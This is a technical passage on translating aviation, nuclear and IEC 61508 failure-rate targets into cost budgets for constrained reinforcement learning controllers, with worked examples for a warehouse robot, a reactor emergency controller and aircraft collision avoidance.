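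The difference is easiest to see as a budget per flight. For a catastrophic failure condition with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour that can occur only at landing, the two methods allow:

| Average flight | FAA: divide by one hour | EASA: divide by flight length |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ per flight | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight |
| 1 hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ per flight | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ per flight |
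| 2.5 hours | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ per flight | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight |
| 10 hours | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ per flight | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ per flight |

On a ten-hour flight, the European method allows ten times as much risk at landing as the American rule, but on flights shorter than an hour it allows less.

A critic on the mathematics website MathPages argues that the one-hour rule is a mistake. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* derives the division by flight length from a count of accidents. In ten million flight hours there are 10⁷/T flights, where T is the average flight length. If a failure condition may cause at most a hundredth of an accident in that time, then

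$$\frac{10^{7}}{T}\times P<10^{-2},\quad\text{which means}\quad \frac{P}{T}<10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

where P is the probability per flight. The flight length enters because it determines how many flights, and so how many landings, fit into a given number of hours. How the danger is distributed within the flight makes no difference.

MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* adds that the division is meant to put airplane models with different flight lengths on an equal footing, measured in deaths per passenger mile. It traces the exception to a vague sentence in the FAA's 1982 and 1988 circulars. A group of experts deliberately removed the sentence from a 2002 draft, but the FAA put a one-hour rule into its 2022 proposal and kept it despite objections.

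The critic is right about the arithmetic. Both regulators define the quantity as occurrences divided by total hours, and dividing by one hour gives that result only if the average flight lasts an hour. But the FAA's rule is meant to make a landing equally safe however long the flight before it. A passenger who cares about the risk of a trip might well prefer that, since even the longest flight has only one landing. The European method controls the number of accidents per hour over the whole fleet.

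The same choice gives three possible budgets for a robot whose only danger is the one-minute passage:

| Hours that count | Time per delivery | Budget per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| All operating time, as in the European method | 10 minutes | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A fixed hour, as in the American rule | 1 hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only time in the passage | 1 minute | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

The American rule gives the loosest budget here, although it is meant to be strict. Under it, a robot making six deliveries an hour could fail at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A fixed hour suits airliners, which mostly fly for longer than that, but not ten-minute episodes.

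For a target stated as a PFH, all operating time is the right choice, because PFH is an average over operation. To also protect the people in the passage at the full target rate, the engineer can add a second constraint to the CMDP, in which only steps in the passage increase the time allowance. That constraint is ten times stricter, and parking elsewhere doesn't help meet it.

### Faults that outlast an episode

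All of these calculations assume that each episode begins with the robot in working order. This is usually true in a simulator, but in a warehouse a hidden sensor fault carries over from one delivery to the next until a test reveals it.

Aviation engineers call such a fault latent. They keep track of it from flight to flight, using a formula that MathPages' *The Arsenal Companion* explains and that both regulators include in their methods. Let P_k be the probability that an item has failed by the end of flight k. For a constant failure rate λ and a flight of T hours,

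$$P_k=P_{k-1}+(1-P_{k-1})\left(1-e^{-\lambda T}\right)$$

The first term is the probability that the fault was already present when the flight began, and the second is the probability that it arises during this flight. When someone checks the item before a flight and repairs it if necessary, P_(k−1) goes back to zero. In a simulator, an episode reset does this automatically every time.

Both the American and the European guidance give the example of an airplane that makes 2.5-hour flights. One item fails unnoticed at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, or every 400 flights. The probability that it has failed reaches about 4 × 10⁻³ just before the check. A second item fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the result is catastrophic if both have failed. On the last flight before the check, the probability that both have failed is about 10⁻⁹. EASA divides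 this by 2.5 hours and gets 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour.

Now suppose an analyst starts each simulated flight with an airplane in perfect condition. The first item then has only 2.5 hours in which to fail, so its failure probability is 10⁻⁵ and the probability of the combination is 2.5 × 10⁻¹² per flight. This is 400 times too low for that last flight and about 200 times too low for the average flight between checks.

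The failure rate alone doesn't determine how many flights a latent fault affects. In an example from MathPages, a latent fault arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If it lasts for ten flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights in which one more failure would be catastrophic. If mechanics check only every 10,000 flights, the fleet makes 70,000 such flights, even though the fault still arises only seven times.

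MathPages also objects that the FAA's 2024 circular handles this badly. Under the circular's text, engineers still add up the probabilities for all flights and divide by the number of flights, N. But its formula for latent faults divides the probability for one unspecified flight by N. If we read that flight as the last one before the check, the item in the example gets 4 × 10⁻³ ÷ 400, or 10⁻⁵, the same figure as in the simulation with resets. The European method averages over all 400 flights and gives 2 × 10⁻³. The criticism of the formula seems justified, and since the circular isn't binding, manufacturers can propose the European calculation instead.

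A latent fault can determine whether the warehouse robot meets its target. Suppose that a sensor fails unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and that a mechanic tests it every 500 hours, or every 3,000 deliveries. The sensor is then broken for an average of 2.5 × 10⁻³ of the time, according to the formula for proof tests. The policy's failure probability per delivery is 10⁻⁸ with a working sensor and 10⁻⁵ with a broken one.

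| | Every delivery starts with a working sensor | Sensor faults last until the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the sensor is broken | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Failures per delivery with a working sensor | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Failures per delivery due to a broken sensor | 8.3 × 10⁻¹² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total per hour | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The robot's failure rate is well below its target of 10⁻⁷ per hour in the simulator but twice the target in the warehouse, where most failures come from a condition that the simulator almost never produces.

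One remedy is to change the start states so that one simulated delivery in 400 begins with a broken sensor. The expected cost then includes the fault at its true frequency. Making each episode as long as the interval between tests would also work, but 500 hours at 20 commands a second is 36 million steps, far too many for ordinary training.

The engineer can also set a separate budget for deliveries that begin with a broken sensor. European certification rules do something similar for catastrophic failure conditions that result from two failures, one of them latent. They limit the probability of the latent fault to 1 in 1,000, and they also limit the probability of the catastrophe once that fault is present. The two-item example above exceeds the first limit, even though its overall probability is below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

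Finally, the robot can test its sensor before each delivery and stay put if the test fails. This makes the simulator's assumption true for every fault the test can find. If the test finds 90 percent of faults and the mechanic finds the rest every 500 hours, the sensor is out of order for about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ of the time. The robot's total then falls to 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is within the target.

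## When does expected cost equal a probability of failure?

The warehouse robot's budget of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per delivery is a failure probability only because the engineer assigns a cost of 1 to the first dangerous failure and 0 to everything else. Many cost functions in safe reinforcement learning assign a cost to every unsafe step, or one that depends on the size of the violation, so the same budget permits a different number of failures.

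Suppose that the robot must stay out of a half-metre zone around each person, and that driving into the zone counts as a dangerous failure. In one delivery, the robot drives 10 centimetres into the zone and takes two seconds to leave it. The total cost depends on the design of the cost function and sometimes on how often the policy acts:

| Cost design | Total at 20 commands a second | Total at 40 commands a second | Relation of expected cost to failure probability |
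|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on entering a failure state, charged once | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 1 for every unsafe step | 40 | 80 | Equal or higher |
| Depth of intrusion in centimetres, at every step | 400 | 800 | None |

### One charge per failure

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) gives a short proof for the first design. It adds two states to the task. A robot that fails moves to the first state, where it incurs a cost of 1 whatever it does. It then moves to the second, absorbing state, which it cannot leave and where it incurs no further cost. Since the robot can pass through the first state at most once, the total cost C is either 0 or 1, and its expected value is exactly the failure probability, however long the violation lasts. In a simulator, ending the episode at the first failure has the same effect as adding the two states.

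Sometimes the episode has to continue after a violation, for instance because the engineer wants the robot to learn to back out of the zone. The engineer can then add to the state a binary variable that records whether a violation has occurred, as Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. The step on which the variable switches has a cost of 1, and all other steps have a cost of 0. The variable has to be part of the state because the cost of a step would otherwise depend on the past, which a CMDP does not allow.

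Ending the episode at a failure can also create an incentive to fail. If the robot loses a little reward for every second it spends on a delivery, a collision stops the losses. Wagener and colleagues avoid this by keeping rewards between 0 and 1 and giving none after a failure, so the robot can't gain reward by failing early.

### One charge per unsafe step

When every unsafe step costs 1, the expected cost is the failure probability multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in a delivery that contains a failure:

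$$\mathbb{E}[C]=P(\text{failure})\times\mathbb{E}[C\mid\text{failure}]$$

If every violation lasts two seconds, the second factor is 40. A budget of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ then allows a failure probability of only 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per delivery, which is 40 times stricter than the target. Raising the control frequency to 40 commands a second makes the limit 80 times stricter than the target, even though the robot moves as before.

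The engineer could compensate by multiplying the budget by 40, which gives 6.7 × 10⁻⁷, but this works only while violations last two seconds. Training can bring the expected cost under the budget by making violations shorter. If they shrink to half a second, or ten steps, the policy can fail with a probability of 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ per delivery, four times the target, and still meet the budget.

It is safer to leave the budget alone. A delivery with a failure has at least one unsafe step, so the expected count can never be lower than the failure probability. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this as an inequality:

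$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step})\le\mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

This is a case of the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Measuring cost in seconds of violation instead of steps would remove the dependence on control frequency, but the inequality would no longer be guaranteed, since a half-second violation would add only 0.5 to the cost.

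The inequality is useful only for small budgets. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a cumulative budget can allow violations in every trajectory if their total stays under the threshold. With the common benchmark budget of 25, a robot could spend 25 steps in the zone on every delivery.

### A charge for depth

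A graded cost tells the training algorithm more than a simple count, because it distinguishes a near miss from a direct hit. But its average doesn't determine how often anything happens. Let each step cost the depth of intrusion in centimetres, and compare two policies whose violations all last two seconds:

- The first intrudes by 1 centimetre in one delivery out of 100. Each violation costs 40, so the average cost is 0.4.
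- The second intrudes by the full 50 centimetres, and so touches the person, in one delivery out of 5,000. Each violation costs 2,000, so the average cost is again 0.4.

The first policy fails 50 times as often as the second, but the budget does not distinguish between them. The average cost also gives no upper bound on the failure probability, because an intrusion can be arbitrarily shallow and incur almost no cost.

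The average cost does bound the probability of a deep intrusion. Touching a person has a cost of at least 50, so by Markov's inequality, a policy with an average cost of 0.4 can do so in at most 0.4 ÷ 50, or 0.8 percent, of deliveries. The second policy's actual rate is 40 times lower than this bound.

A graded cost can also bound the probability of any failure if it is never lower than the 0-or-1 cost it replaces. Wagener and colleagues used such a cost in their experiments, based on the distance to the unsafe region. Its expected value is at least the failure probability. Because the policy incurs cost for coming close to the unsafe region as well as for failing, the constraint is stricter than the target.

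### What discounting does to the budget

So far γ has been 1, but training algorithms usually use a lower value. At γ = 0.99, the weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, which is called the effective horizon. At 20 commands a second, 100 steps take five seconds, while a delivery takes ten minutes.

If a failure is equally likely at each of the 12,000 steps, the undiscounted expected cost is 12,000 times the failure probability per step, while the discounted cost is 100 times that probability. An engineer who trains on discounted costs but keeps the budget of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ lets the robot fail 120 times too often. The resulting rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour is too high even for SIL 1.

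The corrected budget multiplies the allowance for one step, λΔt, by the sum of the weights over the n steps of the delivery:

$$d_\gamma=\lambda\,\Delta t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}$$

For the robot this comes to 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, the expected number of failures in five seconds at the target rate. Values of γ closer to 1 need less correction:

| γ | Effective horizon | Corrected budget | Excess failures if left uncorrected | Weight of a failure halfway through |
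|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 seconds | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 120 times | 6.5 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 0.999 | 50 seconds | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 12 times | 0.0025 |
| 0.9999 | 500 seconds | 9.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 times | 0.55 |
| 1 | The whole delivery | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | None | 1 |

The correction assumes that the failure rate is the same throughout the delivery. Suppose instead that in every delivery the robot drives safely for two minutes and then hits someone. That failure has a weight of 0.99²⁴⁰⁰, or 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is below even the corrected budget, so the policy would satisfy the constraint.

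Wagener and colleagues show what the discounted cost does measure when each failure is charged once:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c_t\right]=(1-\gamma)\sum_{h}\gamma^{h}\,P(\text{failure by step }h)$$

The right-hand side is the failure probability of an episode of random length, which stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, these episodes last about 100 steps on average, and roughly one in 30 billion reaches two minutes. The discounted cost is therefore a probability of failure, but for a delivery that usually ends within seconds.

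A discounted budget can limit the probability of failure regardless of when failures occur. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) prove in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that a policy stays safe up to a chosen step k with probability at least 1 − δ if its expected discounted count of unsafe steps is at most δγᵏ. This bound treats every violation as if it occurred at step k. If k is the last step of the robot's delivery, the budget is about 7 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is far too small to use.

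A more practical remedy is to start training episodes at random points in the delivery. Each discounted sum then covers roughly the next five seconds, and together the starting points cover the whole ten minutes. The budget of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to the average over these starts, provided the robot would reach them equally often in real operation. Whatever the training method, the engineer should check the finished policy against the undiscounted budget.

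### An allowance for each step

Paternain and colleagues also have a result for undiscounted costs, which turns a limit on the whole episode into an allowance for each step. Let the steps run from 0 to T (here T counts steps, not hours), and let δ be the tolerated probability of at least one unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* writes the result as a cost function. A safe step costs −δ/(T+1), an unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T+1), and the expected total must not exceed zero.

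The per-step allowances add up to δ over the episode, so the constraint keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ. By the union bound, the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most δ. With δ = 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, the robot's allowance per step is again 1.4 × 10⁻¹².

The constraint is stricter than it needs to be, because it still counts every step of a long violation. Paternain and colleagues show that it can be met if some policy has a failure probability of at most δ/(T+1) for the whole episode, which for the robot is 1.4 × 10⁻¹² per delivery. This bound covers the worst case, in which a robot that fails stays in the zone for all 12,000 steps. If violations never last longer than two seconds, a failure probability of 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per delivery is low enough.

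Chen and colleagues show that this strictness reduces the achievable reward by at most δT/(T+1) multiplied by a factor that measures how much the best achievable reward would rise if the constraint were slightly looser. This factor depends on δ and is large when the constraint is hard to satisfy, so the loss may not be negligible even when δ is tiny.

The Caltech team's addition is a bound for the discounted case. If the policy meets the constraint with γ below 1, its failure probability is at most δκ, where

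$$\kappa=\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{(T+1)(1-\gamma)\gamma^{T}}$$

The factor κ approaches 1 as γ approaches 1, but for a fixed γ it grows quickly with the number of steps in an episode. The team trained with γ = 0.99 on ten-second episodes. Its humanoid robot acted 50 times a second with δ = 0.1, which makes κ about 30 and the bound 3. Its drone acted 100 times a second with δ = 0.05, which makes κ about 2,300 and the bound 115. Since no probability exceeds 1, neither bound guarantees anything. Dividing the allowance by κ would restore the guarantee but make the constraint much stricter.

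The team trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its height, and a small Crazyflie drone to keep 10 centimetres away from obstacles. The policies violated their limits in far fewer episodes than policies trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm without safety constraints. On the squatting task, they were also safer than policies trained with CPO or a constrained version of PPO. Ordinary PPO did about as well with the right penalty for violations, but that penalty varied greatly from task to task. The new policies then ran on the real robots without further training.

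So the evidence that these policies are safe is their observed violation rate rather than the theorem. The team acknowledges that its guarantees are loose compared with the safety achieved, and that the experiments did not meet some of the theory's assumptions, such as the required number of simulated runs per update. The tolerated probabilities are also millions of times higher than the warehouse robot's.

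The team first tried a cost that depends only on whether the whole episode was safe. Learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was so sparse. The team then switched to the per-step cost and smoothed it, so that the allowance for a safe step shrinks as the robot approaches the limit. An engineer who uses the exact 0-or-1 cost should expect the same problem, and expect it to be much worse at a failure probability of 10⁻⁸.

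### Stating the probability directly

The engineer can also write the requirement directly as a probability, rather than design a cost whose average equals one. Wachi and colleagues list this form as the joint chance constraint, which requires that the probability of at least one unsafe step in the episode not exceed a threshold. They call it quite challenging to solve directly and report that most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

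Training improves a policy by small changes to its parameters, and the standard gradient formulas for choosing those changes apply to sums of rewards or costs. The probability that a whole trajectory is safe isn't such a sum, so these formulas don't apply to it directly. Chen and colleagues derived a gradient for it that the usual algorithms can use. Adding an absorbing failure state also solves the problem, because it turns the probability into an expected sum.

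Failures remain rare in simulation with either method. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that sorts simulated runs from best to worst and requires the run at a chosen quantile to meet the constraint. If one run in 100 may fail, a thousand runs leave about ten beyond the quantile. If the allowed probability of failure is 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per delivery, it takes about 60 million simulated deliveries to leave one beyond it. With fewer deliveries, the test only checks that the worst one was safe.

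Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, consider a more general requirement, that the total cost of an episode stay under a budget with high probability. This suits harm that builds up, such as battery wear. The chance of going over budget depends on how much cost has already accumulated, so Lu and Yi add the remaining budget to the state. They can then calculate the probability of a violation step by step, backwards from the end of the episode.

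They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed for learning grows with 1/ρ², where the safety margin ρ is the tolerated probability of a violation minus the comparison policy's violation probability. The robot's margin can't exceed 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, so 1/ρ² is at least 3.6 × 10¹⁵. That figure is probably too pessimistic for a rare failure, because the worst case includes large tolerated probabilities, which are harder to estimate to a fixed precision. Their method also assumes a planner that can find the best policy among those certified as safe, and they don't claim that this planner would run in a reasonable time.

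A chance constraint can also encourage deliberate failure. Schmid and colleagues give an example in which a controller chooses once between giving up and trying. Giving up has zero cost but counts as unsafe, while trying has a cost of 1 and ends safely half the time. If the controller must end safely at least 25 percent of the time, the policy with the lowest expected cost gives up on half the runs. Trying every time would double the probability of ending safely, and each safe run would still have a cost of 1.

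Schmid and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simulated delivery robot that had to arrive safely 60 percent of the time. The standard policy sometimes abandoned the delivery to save energy. They therefore minimise the cost of safe runs only. This lowered the average cost of a successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7, but it makes the problem larger because the state must now include the cost accumulated so far. Their objection applies equally to a CMDP with an absorbing failure state, where the best policy will fail as often as its budget allows if failing improves the objective. A safety engineer sets a failure-rate target to limit the failures that remain despite efforts to prevent them, not to permit failures that improve performance.

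*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz et al., 2026) states the requirement as a probability of survival. Each step has a continuation probability between 0 and 1, which is lower when the step violates a limit. The constraint requires the process to survive to a random end time with at least a given probability. The same continuation probabilities scale down the rewards, so for a fixed trade-off between reward and survival, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a constant added to the reward. On a simulated human body with 90 muscles, the method matched an existing one in how realistic the gait looked and reached its best result after 21 million steps instead of 90 million.

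Survival in this formulation is part of the model and need not correspond to anything physical. If the continuation probability is 0.9 for each step in the zone, the robot has a 1.5 percent chance of surviving a two-second violation at 20 commands a second and a 0.02 percent chance at 40. To get a real failure probability, the engineer must set the continuation probability to 0 for a dangerous failure and 1 for everything else. The constraint is then the same as Wagener and colleagues', including the random end time, which at γ = 0.99 usually comes within the first few seconds of the delivery.

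## What if an episode is the response to a rare event?

The warehouse robot meets people all day, so its dangerous moments occur during ordinary deliveries. Other controllers act only after something has gone wrong. For example, a program that cools a chemical reactor during a power failure may not be needed for ten years. It makes sense to start each of its training episodes with the power failure, but the budget must then depend on how often the power fails. Nuclear engineers already have a procedure for this kind of calculation.

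### From a lost power line to core damage

According to the NRC's history of its safety goals, no method for calculating the safety of this type of reactor existed until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Probabilistic risk assessment, the method that grew out of that study, begins with a list of initiating events. For each one, analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a protective action can succeed or fail. Each path ends in a safe state or in core damage. The frequency of a path is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along it. The plant's core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all paths that end in core damage.

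Loss of offsite power is an example of a rare event that demands a response. Even after a reactor shuts down, its fuel gives off heat, and the pumps that remove it normally run on electricity from the grid. *Loss of Offsite Power 2009 Update* (2011) counts 37 such losses at operating US reactors and estimates a frequency of 0.028 per reactor per year of operation, or one in about 36 years. When offsite power is lost, diesel generators should start. If they all fail, the plant is in station blackout and depends on a steam-driven pump, which works only until the batteries that control it run down. In *Station Blackout Risk Evaluation for Nuclear Power Plants (Draft)*, Eide, Wierman and Rasmuson (2005) measure the risk from this chain of events by core damage frequency.

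The simplified tree below uses the published frequency estimate of 0.028, but its branch probabilities are round numbers for illustration. All diesels fail with probability 0.005, the steam-driven pump fails with probability 0.02, and power returns too late with probability 0.03.

| Path after the loss of power | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesels work | 0.028 × 0.995 | 2.8 × 10⁻² | Safe |
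| Diesels fail, pump works, power returns in time | 0.028 × 0.005 × 0.98 × 0.97 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | Safe |
| Diesels fail, pump works, power returns too late | 0.028 × 0.005 × 0.98 × 0.03 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | Core damage |
| Diesels fail, pump fails | 0.028 × 0.005 × 0.02 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | Core damage |

The two bad paths add up to 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year, about 7 percent of the core-damage objective of 10⁻⁴. Dividing by 0.028 losses of power per year gives a conditional failure probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per loss of power. Burst pipes, failed feedwater pumps and other initiating events have their own event trees, but Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024) notes that losses of offsite power can make up most of the risk from internal events at some plants.

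Each branch probability must reflect what has already happened. A storm that brings down the power lines may also delay the repair crew, so power is more likely to return late after a storm than after a fault in the plant's own switchyard. The laboratory reports that weather caused 16 percent of the losses from 1987 to 2008 and 33 percent from 2009 to 2023. An analyst who uses one average repair time for all losses would have to revise it to reflect this shift, even if losses were no more frequent overall.

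### A budget for each initiating event

An event tree translates easily into reinforcement learning. The episode starts with the initiating event and ends when the plant reaches a stable state or the protection fails. If the first failure costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected cost of such an episode is the conditional failure probability. Let f_i be the yearly frequency of initiating event i, d_i the cost budget for episodes that start with it, and F the tolerable number of failures per year. The budgets must satisfy

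$$\sum_i f_i d_i\le F$$

The budget for each episode no longer depends on the episode's length. The target is per year and the initiating events determine the number of episodes, so a slow recovery gets the same budget as a quick one. The warehouse robot's budget had to grow with the length of a delivery because its target was per hour of driving.

Suppose a learned controller handles emergencies in a chemical reactor, where a failure means a runaway reaction, and F is 10⁻⁴ per year. An ingredient flows in too fast once a year, the power fails once in ten years, and a cooling pipe bursts once in a thousand years. If the engineer gives each event a third of F, each event's budget is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ divided by its frequency. Alternatively, the engineer can give every event the same budget, which is F divided by the total frequency of 1.101 per year, or about 9.1 × 10⁻⁵.

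| Initiating event | Frequency per year | Budget, equal split of F | Failures per year, equal split | Failures per year, uniform budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient flows too fast | 1 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Power failure | 0.1 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Burst cooling pipe | 0.001 | 3.3 × 10⁻² | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | 1.101 | | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

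Both schemes meet the target, but the uniform budget is 370 times stricter than the other for a burst pipe, which is probably the hardest of the three emergencies to handle. In return, it allows only 2.7 times as many failures when an ingredient flows too fast.

These budgets are also far easier to test than an hourly target. At the equal-split limits, a simulator would produce on average one failure in 30,000 episodes of fast flow, 3,000 of power failure or 30 of burst pipes. The warehouse robot needed 60 million deliveries. The tests need fewer episodes only because the event frequencies are assumed to be known. Engineers have to get those frequencies from other sources, and for the rarest events the methods listed by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, include expert opinion.

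### How to divide the yearly target

The sum leaves the engineer free to choose the split. A sensible choice puts more of F where safety is harder to buy. Suppose that every tenfold reduction in the failure probability for event i takes the same amount of effort, and let k_i be proportional to that effort. The total effort is then the sum of k_i ln(1/d_i). Minimising it with the constraint at its limit gives

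$$f_i d_i=F\,\frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}$$

Each event should receive a share of F proportional to its k_i. An equal split is therefore best when a tenfold improvement is equally hard for every event. If it is three times as hard for burst pipes as for the other two events, the share for burst pipes rises to 60 percent and the budgets become 2 × 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻².

Alternatively, the engineer can let the training algorithm choose the split by constraining only the sum. Training could draw the starting events in their natural proportions and require an average cost of at most 9.1 × 10⁻⁵. This equals the uniform budget but applies to the average over all episodes, so the policy may fail more often in some emergencies if it fails less often in others. But only one episode in 1,101 would start with a burst pipe. Training could instead use equal numbers of all three events and multiply the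 cost of each failure by that event's frequency.

Any of these schemes may leave a very rare event without protection. If an earthquake with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year is added, an equal split among four events gives it a budget of 2.5, which is no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. A controller that failed in every earthquake would use only a tenth of F. To avoid this, the engineer can cap each budget at, say, 0.1, whatever the event's frequency. The NRC's advisory committee did something comparable in 1980, when it proposed a limit on large releases of radioactivity that applied once the fuel had melted. The committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that melting was much rarer than 10⁻⁴ per year, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures.

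### The low-demand rule in IEC 61508

With a single initiating event, the constraint becomes d ≤ F/f. This is the earlier formula for hazardous events, rearranged to give the target for a low-demand function, as in the IEC text in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*:

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{\text{tolerable hazard rate}}{\text{demand rate}}$$

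Here, the hazard rate is the rate of hazardous events that still occur with the protection in place. If a plant can tolerate 10⁻⁴ such events per year and a demand occurs once every ten years, the protection can fail on at most one demand in 1,000.

By the same table of ranges, the three equal-split budgets correspond to SIL 4 for fast flow, SIL 3 for power failures and SIL 1 for burst pipes. A single function that handled all three at the uniform budget would fall in the SIL 4 range. But it would face 1.101 demands a year, just over the limit for low-demand mode, so its target would instead be an hourly rate of 10⁻⁴ ÷ 8,760, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the SIL 3 range. The levels differ because the standard's two columns are related by a factor of 10,000 hours, while a year has only 8,760.

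The engineer also has to count how often episodes start. IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022) treats the rate of initiating events and the rate of safety demands as separate parameters. If an ordinary relief valve handles nine out of ten fast flows, and the learned controller's episodes start only when the valve has failed, f is 0.1 per year rather than 1.

For hidden hardware faults, multiplying by the demand rate stops working when demands are frequent. Hokstad, in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, shows that PFDavg itself depends on the demand rate if each demand also serves as a test. The effect is easy to derive for the single sensor described earlier, with failure rate λ and a perfect test every T hours. A fault does harm only if a demand arrives before the next test. If demands arrive at random at a rate of f per hour and someone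 repairs the sensor as soon as a fault comes to light, then

$$\text{hazardous events per hour}=\lambda\left(1-\frac{1-e^{-fT}}{fT}\right)$$

This is close to the familiar product, λT/2 × f, when demands are rare, and approaches λ when they are frequent. That limit agrees with Analog Devices' *Hazardous event rate*, which notes that hazardous events can't outnumber the undetected failures that cause them. For a sensor with a λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, the product overstates the hazardous events by 36 percent at one demand a year and by a factor of 5.6 at ten a year.

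The ceiling applies to the hardware around a learned policy, but not to the policy's own errors. If the policy mishandles one demand in 100 and nobody retrains it, ten times as many demands will produce ten times as many failures. The simple product is therefore the right formula for these errors at any demand rate.

### Collision avoidance between aircraft

ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, uses a decision rule of this kind, computed from a Markov decision process. It is the successor to TCAS, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Mykel Kochenderfer and other engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed its logic for the FAA. An episode is one encounter between two aircraft. The state includes their relative altitude, their vertical speeds and the time until they are closest, and each action is to give the pilot an instruction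 or none.

The engineers modeled aircraft movement probabilistically and assigned a large cost to a near mid-air collision (two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). They assigned small costs to alerts and changes of instruction, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them needlessly. A computer works backwards from the end of the encounter to find the expected cost of every action in every state. The results are stored in a table on the aircraft, and the onboard system looks up the best action about once a second.

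This differs from a CMDP because a collision has a fixed penalty and the calculation uses no budget. The designers simulate very large numbers of encounters, measure how often aircraft come too close and how often the system alerts, and adjust the costs if the balance between the two is wrong.

Safety analysts summarise the outcome as a risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision per encounter with the system divided by the probability without it. To get a rate per flight hour, they also need to know how often encounters occur:

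$$\text{rate per hour}=\text{encounters per hour}\times P(\text{near collision without the system})\times\text{risk ratio}$$

Suppose an aircraft has one encounter per 10,000 flight hours, one encounter in 100 would become a near collision without the system, and the target is 10⁻⁷ near collisions per hour. The budget is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻³ near collisions per encounter, so the system needs a risk ratio of 0.1. If traffic doubles and encounters become twice as frequent, the same ratio gives twice the target rate.

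The risk ratio includes both the near collisions that the system fails to prevent and those it causes by sending an aircraft into the path of another that would have missed it. Suppose 10,000 out of a million encounters would be near collisions without the system. If the system fails to resolve 700 of these and causes 300 new ones, the ratio is 0.1. Testing only those 10,000 encounters would leave out the 300 new near collisions and give a ratio of 0.07. A reinforcement learning engineer who starts every episode in a real emergency makes the same mistake, because the episodes include no harmless situations that the controller could make dangerous.

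### Events missing from the list

The constraint covers only the initiating events that someone has thought of. Suppose the chemical reactor's controller exactly meets its target, but nobody considered a contaminated ingredient, which arrives once in 100 years. If the controller has never trained on that case and fails in half of such cases, contamination adds 5 × 10⁻³ failures per year, which is 50 times F.

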